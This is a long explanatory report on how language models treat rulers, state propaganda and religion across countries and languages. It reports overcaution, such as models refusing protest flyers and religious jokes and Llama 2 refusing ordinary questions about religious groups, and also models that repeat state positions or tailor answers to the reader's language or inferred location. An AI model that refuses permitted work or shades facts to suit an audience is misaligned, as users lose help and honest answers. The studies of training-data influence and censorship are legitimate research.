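Several models that refused to make flyers against a government still gave harsh answers about it when the Board asked yes-or-no questions. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers against Xi Jinping. But whenever it answered whether a user should support a leader or institution in a restrictive country, it answered no, nearly always citing human rights. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused all five Xi flyers, and only 3% of its 31 yes-or-no answers about Chinese targets were favourable. Looking only at the flyers would therefore give the false impression that both models favour Xi.

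Strangely, the models taken together were more likely to deny that there were good reasons to protest in restrictive countries than in permissive ones. Of the 232 such answers about restrictive countries, 133 (57%) came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive ones. Many of these answers addressed whether protesting was safe, but the Board had asked whether there were good reasons to protest, and danger to the protester doesn't make a grievance weaker.

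DeepSeek's models are the clearest exception, because their answers favoured the government of their developer's home country. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about Chinese targets were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkish targets were favourable, so it doesn't favour restrictive governments in general. A developer's home country is a poor predictor of what its models advise about family and work, but DeepSeek's does predict how its models write about that country's rulers. By contrast, only 3% of Grok 4 Fast's 31 answers about US targets were favourable.

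These percentages are less reliable than the refusal rates. They exclude refusals, so the models that refuse least have the most influence on the totals, and some of the percentages are based on only a few dozen replies.

### State media in the training text

The Board tested only English and did not identify the causes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated one possible cause, the text that governments circulate, in *State media control influences large language models*. Their *Nature* article reports six studies, five of them about China.

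Chinese newspapers print some articles from scripts that the Communist Party's Publicity Department supplies. The researchers had 530,694 of these, along with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared them with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, and counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the official sites would miss most of them.

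Companies don't publish their models' training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised state-coordinated text. Waight and colleagues gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such text and checked whether they could supply the other ten. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of the time completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The models were therefore probably trained on state-coordinated text, but the study doesn't show that this changed their answers.

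The third study experimented on Llama 2, a small, downloadable Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining with one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. Each version then received the same training in following English instructions. GPT-4o compared each version's replies to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained version gave the reply more favourable to China's government in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", a version trained on ten times as many scripted articles replied that China is a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

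This is the strongest causal evidence in the article because the researchers chose what each version of the model was trained on. It shows that text like the state's articles can shift a model, but not how far such text has shifted commercial models, which are trained on vastly more material. Text that comes late in training also tends to have more influence than earlier text, and here the state's articles came after everything except the instructions.

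In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the replies to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the one more favourable to the government or leader in question. For China, they chose the reply to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other countries the figure was 52.8%, no better than guessing. A version with machine judges covered more models, and the larger model in both families showed a stronger lean (88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5). Evidently, greater size did not fix the problem in that generation. The fifth study found the same lean using real users' questions about Xi or the Party.

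Only the language of the prompt changed between Chinese and English, so the comparison shows that language affects the answers. It does not show why Chinese leads to friendlier ones. The cause could be scripted articles, censorship that removes criticism from the web, or the sincere opinions of people who write in Chinese.

The last study tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey and Sweden, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in the local language relative to English. This result is correlational, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many other ways, including how much text their people put online. Still, the pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It disappeared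 when they asked about the United States or China in the same local languages, so it isn't just that some languages produce more favourable answers about every government.

### Newer models, and models outside China

Most of the models in those six studies are obsolete, although Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation, Chinese–English and 37-country studies with the newest models available when they published. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) brings the evidence up to October 2026. For Vals AI, a company that tests models, Ozerov put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Most models still gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. This difference was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones.

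Ozerov then added an instruction saying that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Some models became more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. The training was the same in both cases and only the supposed audience changed, so part of the language effect may come from models adjusting to the reader they infer. They could have learned to do this from text in which writers in Beijing and Boston describe China differently, but a developer would tackle it differently from a surplus of propaganda in the training data.

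Refusal was a minor part of the lean in most recent Chinese models. DeepSeek's latest often refused political questions, but the others rarely did and instead endorsed official positions. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes a lot, and more of the models' reasoning was about what the test expected. The Board's opinion questions all demanded a yes or no, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

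Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a similar benchmark in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the company put 967 hand-picked questions, on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Taiwan and Xinjiang, to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. By Aleph Alpha's own grading, between 17% and 41% of their answers were balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for the French model Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and firms that might otherwise use Chinese models, so it profits from a wide gap between those models and others. But its main finding, that some Chinese models tend to refuse while others repeat propaganda, agrees with the Vals test.

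Aleph Alpha also found the Party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to records generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, which made up about 3,500 of the 9.3 million records that Nvidia used to train the model further. The claim is surprising because that is only roughly one record in 2,700, and nobody seems to have tested it by retraining the model without those records.

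Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, found a similar leak in another French model. In 69 of 70 replies to questions in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium answered "no" or denied that the camps exist. It did so in none of ten replies in French and English. Mistral's newest large model refused, in Chinese, to write a tribute to the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes gave Chinese law as the reason. This is one person's test in a newsletter, but the difference between languages is hard to attribute to chance. It is also hard to attribute to company policy, since a company that wanted to please Beijing would be unlikely to do so only in Chinese.

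### Four causes

Training text is the best explanation for answers that change with the language. The Llama 2 experiment shows that it can have this effect, and the Mistral case suggests that it does so even where no Chinese regulator is involved. But it doesn't explain the refused flyers well, because the Board wrote in English and several of the models that refused to criticise a government also gave unfavourable yes-or-no answers about it. If state media in the training text had caused the refusals, those answers should have been favourable.

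Safety training better explains the results for flyers. In post-training, developers teach models not to help with requests that could get somebody hurt, and a protest flyer in Phnom Penh might do that. A model that applies this lesson broadly will be more careful about Cambodia than about Chile, even if its developers never thought about lèse-majesté. It would also refuse flyers more often than limericks, as nearly all the models did. If it also learned to avoid "sensitive" subjects, it might refuse to criticise Taiwan's president too. The Oversight Board similarly suspects that weak associations from training data explain some of the differences, and that later alignment training explains the more consistent ones.

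Developer policy probably explains the refusals to give opinions, because these hardly depend on the country. There is also some evidence of policies that vary by country. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that a Chinese model recited instructions to avoid political or sensitive topics for countries such as Kenya and Belgium, with no such ban for the United States. The recited text may be as unreliable as Claude Sonnet 4's universal rule about leaders, so the actual instructions would be better evidence.

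Legal duty matters most for Chinese developers. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes mandatory registration before a public launch and a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three leading Chinese chatbots about the life of Liu Xiaobo, China's imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, and none gave any information. Chinese law still leaves room for variation, at least in models that reach users abroad. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model in the Vals test, answered yes and listed the evidence. Thai and Cambodian law evidently did not compel Google or xAI to make their models refuse an English request from Australia, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer.

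### What engineers could fix

Mistral Medium's answers about Xinjiang are a technical fault, because they contradict each other on a matter of fact and the French ones show that the model has the information. A developer could have the model work out its answer in one language and then translate it, or could train it until its answers agree. Waight and colleagues warn that such a repair might hide the inconsistency without removing the state's influence, because a model could become consistent by giving the state's account in every language. The developer would therefore also need to check the answers against good evidence.

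Misplaced caution is also partly a technical problem. Engineers can write pairs of requests that differ only in the ruler's name and train the model until it treats both alike. They can also train it to find out where a protest is before it considers the risk to the protester. But the pairs don't determine whether the model should write both flyers or neither. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.2 each treat permissive and restrictive countries almost identically, and someone at each company has to decide which model is the better assistant.

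Where the difference comes from policy or law, the model may be doing what its maker wants. Outsiders can sometimes undo the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B in October with the censorship removed, though by 1 November nobody else had replicated its measurements. Ozerov found that some altered Qwen models endorse official positions less often, but that the original lean can still resurface. Better tools may prevent that. Whether this would count as solving a technical problem depends on whether the tools override the wishes of Chinese people or those of the Chinese state.

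### A population's values and a government's restrictions

A government's restrictions are evidence of what its officials don't want people to say, which may differ from the population's values, meaning what people would say if nobody punished them for it. Officials and the public may also agree, as when a law against insulting a king is popular. But a model that learns from published text, or from the caution that a law produces, has no direct way to distinguish the officials' wishes from the public's values.

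In China's case, at least part of what models learn reflects the state's control of speech. Scripted articles shifted Llama 2's answers more than other state-controlled news about the same events, and both were in Chinese, so language and subject can't explain the difference. Across the 37 countries, answers tended to be friendlier where the press was less free. By contrast, Amayuelas and colleagues found no link between how models' answers shift with language and what speakers of those languages tell the World Values Survey. The two projects covered different topics, so this is only a hint that language effects follow what people are allowed to publish more closely than what they believe. Vals also found slightly more favourable answers in simplified characters, used in mainland China, than in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

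Some of the lean may still reflect sincere opinion. Training Llama 2 on ordinary Chinese web pages also made it friendlier to China's government, though less so than training it on the scripts did, and plenty of people who write in Chinese are proud of their country. Nobody can measure that pride from web text, because censors have removed many of the posts that would count against it, and adding more text of the same kind would repeat the distortion.

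The benchmarks have a related weakness. Vals counts an answer as leaning toward China if it portrays the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or if it sides with government authority on a question of principle. That works for factual questions, such as whether the camps exist. But a Chinese citizen who has thought about whether a government should put order before free speech, and prefers order, would get the same score as a Publicity Department script. A model could therefore lower its score by no longer expressing an opinion that many people hold, as well as by repeating less propaganda.

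In Thailand, people can go to prison for insulting the king, so their silence is poor evidence that they respect him. If an anonymous survey found that most Thais wanted the law, their disagreement with anyone who wants the limerick, including other Thais, would be structural. We can't learn what Thais think from Gemini 3 Pro's refusals, because they would read the same whether nine in ten Thais revered the king or only one in ten did.

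## How do models handle blasphemy and religious offence?

Fear of punishment affects what people publish about religion, just as it affects what they publish about kings. But many believers would object to blasphemy even if no law forbade it. Someone might ask a model to describe a blasphemy law, to judge whether the law is right, or to write something that a believer would find blasphemous. A description can be checked against facts, but there is no agreed standard for judging the law or for what the model should be willing to write.

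Denmark shows how many details a model must get right to describe a country's blasphemy laws. According to doc.surf's *blasphemy law*, an online encyclopedia entry, the Danish law led to only two convictions after 1866, in 1938 and 1946, yet 66% of Danes supported it in a 2012 survey. Parliament repealed it in 2017, then in 2023 banned the improper treatment of important religious texts in public. A model that says Denmark has no blasphemy law may be right by some definitions, but it would mislead someone planning to burn a Quran in Copenhagen. Newer training text or a web search would correct this, as it would correct errors about Belgium's law on insulting the king.

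Text that one believer considers blasphemous can be part of another's creed. Pakistani law forbids Ahmadis, a religious minority, to call themselves Muslims, although they believe they are. Christians say that Jesus is the son of God, which Muslims consider a grave falsehood about God. If a model refused to write anything that some believer found blasphemous, it couldn't help an Ahmadi or a Christian write a sermon.

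### The arguments over blasphemy laws

The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In paragraph 48 of its General Comment 34 (2011), it considers laws against disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, incompatible with the treaty unless they target advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Even then, a law may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers, and states may not use it to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. The reasoning is that rights belong to people, so mocking Muslims' beliefs doesn't violate their rights in the way that inciting a mob against them does. There is also a practical worry that a state that punishes blasphemy has to decide whose beliefs to protect, and minorities like Asia Bibi's tend to lose.

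One reply from defenders of these laws is that insults to Islam encourage discrimination against Muslims and provoke violence. Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states, made this argument when the organisation backed UN resolutions against the "defamation of religions" from 1999 to 2010. A deeper reply is that insulting a belief also injures the believer. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued in 2009 that for many devout Muslims, the Danish cartoons of Muhammad injured their relationship with him, since they model their lives on him and feel close to him. Mahmood doubted that courts could repair such an injury. But if this account is right, human rights lawyers assume a particular idea of religion when they distinguish between people and beliefs.

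Human rights institutions don't all agree either. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's conviction of a woman who had suggested that Muhammad was a paedophile, and accepted that Austria could act to protect religious feelings and religious peace.

A model that presents the dispute over punishing blasphemy as Islam against human rights misrepresents Islam, because Muslim scholars themselves disagree about whether and how to punish it. The Quran condemns insults to God and the Prophet but sets no explicit penalty for courts to impose, so jurists have relied on reports of the Prophet's life and on the argument that a Muslim who insults him has left Islam. Classical jurists of the Maliki and Hanbali schools generally held that such a Muslim should be executed even if he repented. Hanafi jurists generally spared a Muslim who repented, and left the punishment of a non-Muslim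 to the judge. Most Pakistani Muslims follow the Hanafi school, yet in 1990 Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court ruled that death was the only acceptable penalty for insulting the Prophet. The Pakistani scholar Javed Ahmad Ghamidi argues that the country's blasphemy law has no basis in Islam.

### What models know about Islamic law

Direct tests of how models handle blasphemy are hard to find. The closest ones cover other parts of Islamic law. They give some idea of how well models know a tradition in which several answers can be correct, but not of how a model would answer a question about insulting the Prophet.

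*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions about worship, marriage and divorce. Each question has an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools, in Arabic and in English, which makes 960 items. One question is about the funeral prayer when the body is elsewhere, which the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe and the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. The rulings come from a standard Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law, so people could grade the answers identically whatever their own religious beliefs.

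GPT-4o did best overall of the six models, with 46% of its answers fully correct in English but only 28% in Arabic. Most of that drop was from fully to partly correct, since the share of entirely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. In English, it was fully correct on 56% of questions about the Hanafi school and 37% about the Maliki school. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. GPT-4o also drafted the questions and graded the answers, though people checked the questions and a sample of the grades. Newer models may well do better.

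*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 items drawn from 38 legal texts, covering seven Sunni and Shia schools of Islamic law. About 71% of the items test simple recall, such as who wrote a book, and the rest require listing legal conditions or reasoning. The best of nine models got 67.65% right, and 21.25% of its answers contained made-up information. Showing the models a few solved examples barely helped, which suggests that their errors came from missing knowledge rather than from misunderstanding the task.

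Some of the questions contained a deliberate mistake, for example that a marriage needs four male witnesses. Six of the nine models accepted such mistakes more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. A similar question about blasphemy would be "Why do all the schools punish every insult to the Prophet with death?" It is worth testing on models because one that accepted the premise would make the tradition look more united and more severe than it is.

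*IslamTrust* measures how far models agree with ethical principles that the Sunni schools share. The best of the leading Arabic-focused models scored 66.5% overall, with 71.43% in Arabic and 61.58% in English. The better score in Arabic doesn't contradict FiqhQA, because the two tests measure different things. A wrong answer in FiqhQA is an error about a tradition, but a low score in IslamTrust may also come from disagreement with the tradition, since a model that knew every principle but rejected some would lose marks. More Islamic text might raise both scores. However, many users would object if their assistant's default answers scored 100% on IslamTrust, while nobody has a reason to object to a perfect score on FiqhQA.

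A test by Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, illustrates the kind of error that better engineering should fix. Holm asked whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims to drink alcohol in a Muslim-majority country. ChatGPT answered yes, under certain conditions, and DeepSeek answered no, though both cited the same classical book, Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*. A reader can check the book to find out which answer misreads it. Mistral's chatbot said it depended on national law, although Holm had asked about Islamic law. Usul.ai, a tool that looks up Islamic texts before it answers, scored eight points out of nine, while the others scored between two and six. Holm used only three questions and graded the answers alone.

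### Advice on changing religion

Advice about leaving a religion is closer to the subject of blasphemy, since many classical jurists treated an insult to the Prophet as a form of apostasy. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, studied such advice in 20 models. Each request came from a user who had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The 14 options included atheism and agnosticism, and gave 182 ordered pairs, so the researchers collected 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 scored each from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). For each religion they subtracted the average score for leaving it from the average score for joining it:

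preference = J − L

If models average 5 when people want to join a religion and 3 when they want to leave it, the preference score for that religion is +2. A score of zero means that the models encourage joining and leaving equally.

Every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, the models treated Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism most favourably, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least favourably. Sunni and Shia Islam scored near zero. Buddhism also averaged near zero, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it strongly while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and others did the opposite. Differences between religions explained about 30% of the variation in scores, general differences between models 15%, and how particular models treated particular religions another 21%. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes much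 of the difference between models.

Israelsen and colleagues don't call these preferences bias, with good reason. When a Jewish user felt drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and of the psychological harm that former members report, which are claims that can be checked. A developer could train the model to encourage conversion equally in both directions, but the model might then have to omit a warning that the user needed. The developer would also have to choose a form of equal treatment, as with rulers. Israelsen and colleagues consider it coherent either to urge caution about every conversion or to support every one.

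The study used one main request, which named no country. Leaving Islam is a crime in some countries, so encouragement that is harmless to one user could endanger another. Six people's grades closely matched GPT 5.4's, which supports the scores, but they graded only 28 answers and knew the study was looking for bias.

### Jokes, insults and company rules

It is also hard to find published tests that ask models for jokes about sacred figures in several religions and languages. So it is unclear whether models avoid joking about Muhammad more than about Jesus or Krishna, or whether they do so more in Urdu than in English.

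The closest work concerns jokes about believers. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes told by one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. Half the requests were friendly and half openly hostile. On average, Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models refused 73% of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60% of requests for a Muslim's joke about a Christian. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes about Muslims 36 percentage points less often when the speaker was a Muslim than when the request didn't specify a speaker.

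Kim and colleagues interpret the pattern as a ranking of groups by privilege, with models stricter about jokes that target less privileged groups. If they are right, the ranking fits some countries better than others. Christians are a large majority in the United States but a small, vulnerable minority in Pakistan, where a Christian who jokes about Muslims takes a greater risk than a Muslim who jokes about Christians. Researchers could add a city to each request to test whether the models' responses change with the location.

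Models' caution about religion can also change quickly. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) examined which emotions models attribute to followers of different religions. Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 55.61% of the requests about Jews and 31.75% of those about Muslims. Llama 3 8B, from the next generation, refused less than 8% for each group. Llama 2's refusals were mostly a technical fault, since the later model answered more of the requests without anyone having to give up a belief.

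The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that some models explain a controversial position more readily than they promote it. It gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests in English, 24 for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 supplied all the arguments but only 58% and 68% of the posts, respectively, while Grok 4 fulfilled every request. The think tank's example topics include transgender athletes and the war in Ukraine but no religious dispute, so the gap may differ for blasphemy.

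Company rules could also affect how models handle religious offence. The Future of Free Speech quotes Mistral AI's ban on promoting hate or discrimination based on an individual's religion. This rule protects people, much as General Comment 34 does. DeepSeek's ban on "offensive" content could also cover a rude verse about a prophet, depending on whose offence counts. Companies have legal reasons for caution too. In 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's replies over alleged insults to the president and to religious values.

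### "Is this law just?"

Suppose a model can answer every question in these tests and more. It can state each school's ruling on insulting the Prophet, quote Pakistan's statute, and summarise General Comment 34 accurately. A user in Lahore then asks it whether the statute is just.

If the model answered from inside the Islamic tradition, it would have to choose between the Federal Shariat Court, which requires the death penalty for blasphemy, and the classical Hanafi jurists, who often did not. Knowing both positions perfectly would not determine which one it should apply. Some religious authorities would also object to the model answering at all. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation in Indonesia, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas (religious rulings) because they lack a scholar's wisdom.

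The model could apply the Covenant, a standard from outside the tradition, and answer no. Pakistan has joined that treaty, so the standard isn't simply foreign. But a user who thinks God's law outranks treaties still has no reason to accept the answer.

A more careful reply would be conditional: the law is required under the court's reading, its mandatory penalty is doubtful under the classical Hanafi reading, and the law is a violation under the Covenant. Each part can be checked, and many people would be satisfied with that reply. It might change some minds, because a Hanafi who supports the law may not know how far it departs from classical Hanafi doctrine. This is the best case for the technical view. If much of the support for the law rests on mistakes about Islamic law, more accurate models could reduce the disagreement without overruling anybody, but nobody seems to have measured how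 much of the support rests on such mistakes.

But the user asked whether the law is just. Adding another correct ruling to the conditional reply would make it longer without answering that question. If the user asks again, the model has to pick a standard or decline to answer.

### Is declining neutral?

Declining to describe a law is reasonable when the model lacks the answer. Atif and colleagues cite a saying among Muslim jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. They told models to admit when they lacked an answer and retested them on a tenth of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then declined 90% of the Arabic questions and was wrong on 1%. In English it declined 20% and was wrong on 40%. The sample was only 48 questions per language, but it shows that a single instruction to be careful can affect two groups of users very differently.

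Refusing is closer to neutral when users ask for a judgement. If the model won't say whether any country's blasphemy law is just, it denies users in Pakistan and New Zealand the same judgement and tells neither that the other is right. But it can still take a side when it explains why it refused. If it says that reasonable people differ, it contradicts both users. If it says that only qualified scholars may judge, it accepts a religious authority that the New Zealander doesn't recognise. A short refusal without a reason avoids both problems but is the least useful response.

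A model can also leave religion out without refusing anything. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, gave 27 models 150 everyday questions about topics such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader earned full credit, yet in every category the models brought religion up less than surveyed Americans expected. They mentioned it more readily for abstract questions about death or meaning than for practical troubles such as grief or addiction. Wingate and colleagues argue that secular advice isn't necessarily neutral, since many people turn to religion for these problems. The result overstates the general gap, because they chose the 150 questions, out of 343, with the largest mismatch between the models' answers and the survey expectations. But their argument doesn't depend on the size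 of the gap. Suggesting a therapist to a grieving widow without ever mentioning her priest or imam reflects a choice about what helps, even if nobody at the company intended it, and so does an unwanted suggestion to pray.

Refusing to write a blasphemous text is the least neutral kind of refusal, because the believer who wants no such text gets everything they asked for and the satirist gets nothing. If the model writes it, the result is reversed. No compromise is possible, because a limerick gentle enough to offend nobody isn't the one the satirist wanted. Refusing is still not impartial, but it is easier to defend as a company's choice because it is far milder than a prison sentence and the satirist can still write the limerick alone.

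A single rule for every religion would also burden some groups more than others. If a developer banned pictures of all religious founders, many Muslims would lose little because they already object to pictures of Muhammad, but a Catholic teacher could no longer illustrate a lesson about Jesus. A ban on mockery alone would allow the teacher's pictures, but someone would still have to decide what counts as mockery.

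## Does more training data remove the differences?

GPT-4o was more accurate on the rulings of the Hanafi school of Islamic law than on those of the Maliki school, perhaps because the web has more Hanafi text. If so, uneven coverage may also explain why models match Egyptian opinion so poorly, and developers could narrow both gaps by collecting more text. This simplest version of the technical claim is partly right.

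### Cultures with little text online

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how much the amount of text in a language matters. They tested two OpenAI models on 94 World Values Survey questions for 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili. They asked each question in the local language and told the models to answer as a citizen of that country. An answer counted as an error if it missed the survey average by at least half of that average. As a stand-in for the amount of text, they used each language's share of the world's websites, which ranged from 49.7% for English to 0.0001% for Hausa.

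The number of websites in a language, on a log scale, accounted for 44% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for its predecessor, GPT-4-turbo. Error rates were more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

Both models are now obsolete, and the measure was crude. It counted an answer of 3 as an error when people averaged 2, but not an answer of 5 when they averaged 8. Still, as the technical claim predicts, the gap between poorly covered and well-covered languages narrowed by 10 percentage points from one model to the next, although part of this came from worse results for well-covered languages, especially American English.

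*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern. Models made smaller errors about countries where more people are online and incomes are higher. Depending on the model, internet access explained 8% to 24% of the variation in error, and income explained 11% to 27%. The task was different, so these figures don't show that the problem has shrunk since 2024. Rich, connected countries also differ from poor ones in many ways besides the amount of text they produce, and neither study separates the effects of these differences.

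Cultural content also becomes scarcer in the data used after pretraining. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had a model label 5.6 million items from public datasets according to whether they had cultural content. The share was 65% in CulturaX, a collection of web text for pretraining. It was 12% in a set of example instructions for post-training, 18% in a set of rated answers, and under 1% in a set that teaches reasoning, mostly through mathematics. The label is loose, covering food, holidays and nearly every translation task, and human annotators often disagreed about it. But a fall from 65% to 12% is probably too large to be an artefact of the labels. A developer could therefore collect plenty of text about Ethiopia and then spend the later stages of training on material that hardly mentions any country.

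### Volume, fluency and size

If more text were enough, a model that handles Danish better should also represent Danes better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, counted how many were in favour, and compared the results with real surveys. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched public opinion better in all four languages. The OpenAI and OLMo families showed no consistent link. The populations studied hold fairly similar views, so the test left less room for improvement than a comparison of Denmark with Egypt would have.

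*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones. The Indian models were no closer to Indian values than the global models were, and the average American survey respondent was a better guide to those values than any of the Indian models. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of pretraining text grounded in Indian life. Some of the Indian models were global models given extra training, so the result is evidence against adding Hindi text late in training, but not against adding data in general.

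The difference between adding words and adding places also appears in the training sets. As Sahu and colleagues included more languages in their count, the share of cultural content soon stopped rising, but the number of places in the data kept growing. Translation without local adaptation doesn't add places, because a mathematics problem about a New York taxi is still about New York when translated into Amharic.

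The evidence on model size is mixed. *Moral Machine* is an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people's choices and found that larger models came closer, roughly according to

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance from human preferences and S is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model ten times as large is therefore about a fifth closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. The target was also a single profile of human preferences, and a model can approach an average without approaching any of the countries that went into it.

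Studies that compare countries find no such steady improvement. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) measured how well models track which countries accept divorce, euthanasia and similar practices. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.44 with the World Values Survey, while a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.04. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was better than an 8-billion-parameter one at recognising hateful and offensive Arabic, but worse on similar tasks in Bengali.

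*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, looked for a broader kind of knowledge. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries, in nine areas such as food, religion and currency, and used the answers to map which countries each model treats as alike. All eight models treated cuisines like currencies, as if neighbouring countries shared no dishes. Larger models were not consistently better. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, reports that Llama's 8-billion-parameter model beat its 70-billion one.

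The human baseline in that study was weak, because it came from only 80 people, who ranked the nine areas by how much they expected countries to differ. They too put national dishes near currencies. The researchers tested only in English and only on downloadable models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the largest current models might do better. Researchers have compared some larger models with the WVS. In Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, GPT-5 had the best average fit, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but every model's fit still varied significantly from country to country. DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well, and the amount of text from those countries doesn't explain why.

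*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and calls data quantity "necessary but insufficient". Training data coverage is among the best predictors of how well a model performs in a language. Results also depend on how the tokenizer splits text in that language, who writes the tests, and whether local people supply the examples and ratings. These are all technical matters that a developer could improve.

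### What a perfect predictor would answer

Suppose a developer has improved all of them, and the model now predicts text from every country perfectly. Write x for the request, y for a possible answer and c for the culture of the person who wrote the text. When the request doesn't reveal c, the best possible prediction is

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|x, c)

The sum runs over all cultures. The first factor, p(c|x), is how likely it is that a text like this comes from culture c. It weights the second factor, p(y|x, c), which is how often people in culture c give answer y.

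Take two invented countries. In country A, 70% of people agree that men make better political leaders, and in country B, 10% do. If A supplies 20% of the relevant text and B supplies 80%, the model agrees

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

of the time. A developer who thinks this unfair to A could balance the two, and the model would then agree 40% of the time. Neither figure matches either country.

More text in the same proportions only makes the 22% figure more precise. Changing the proportions moves the model closer to one country and further from the other. At 22%, the model is 48 points from A and 12 from B, and at 40% it is 30 points from each. The two gaps add up to 60 points for any figure between those of the two countries.

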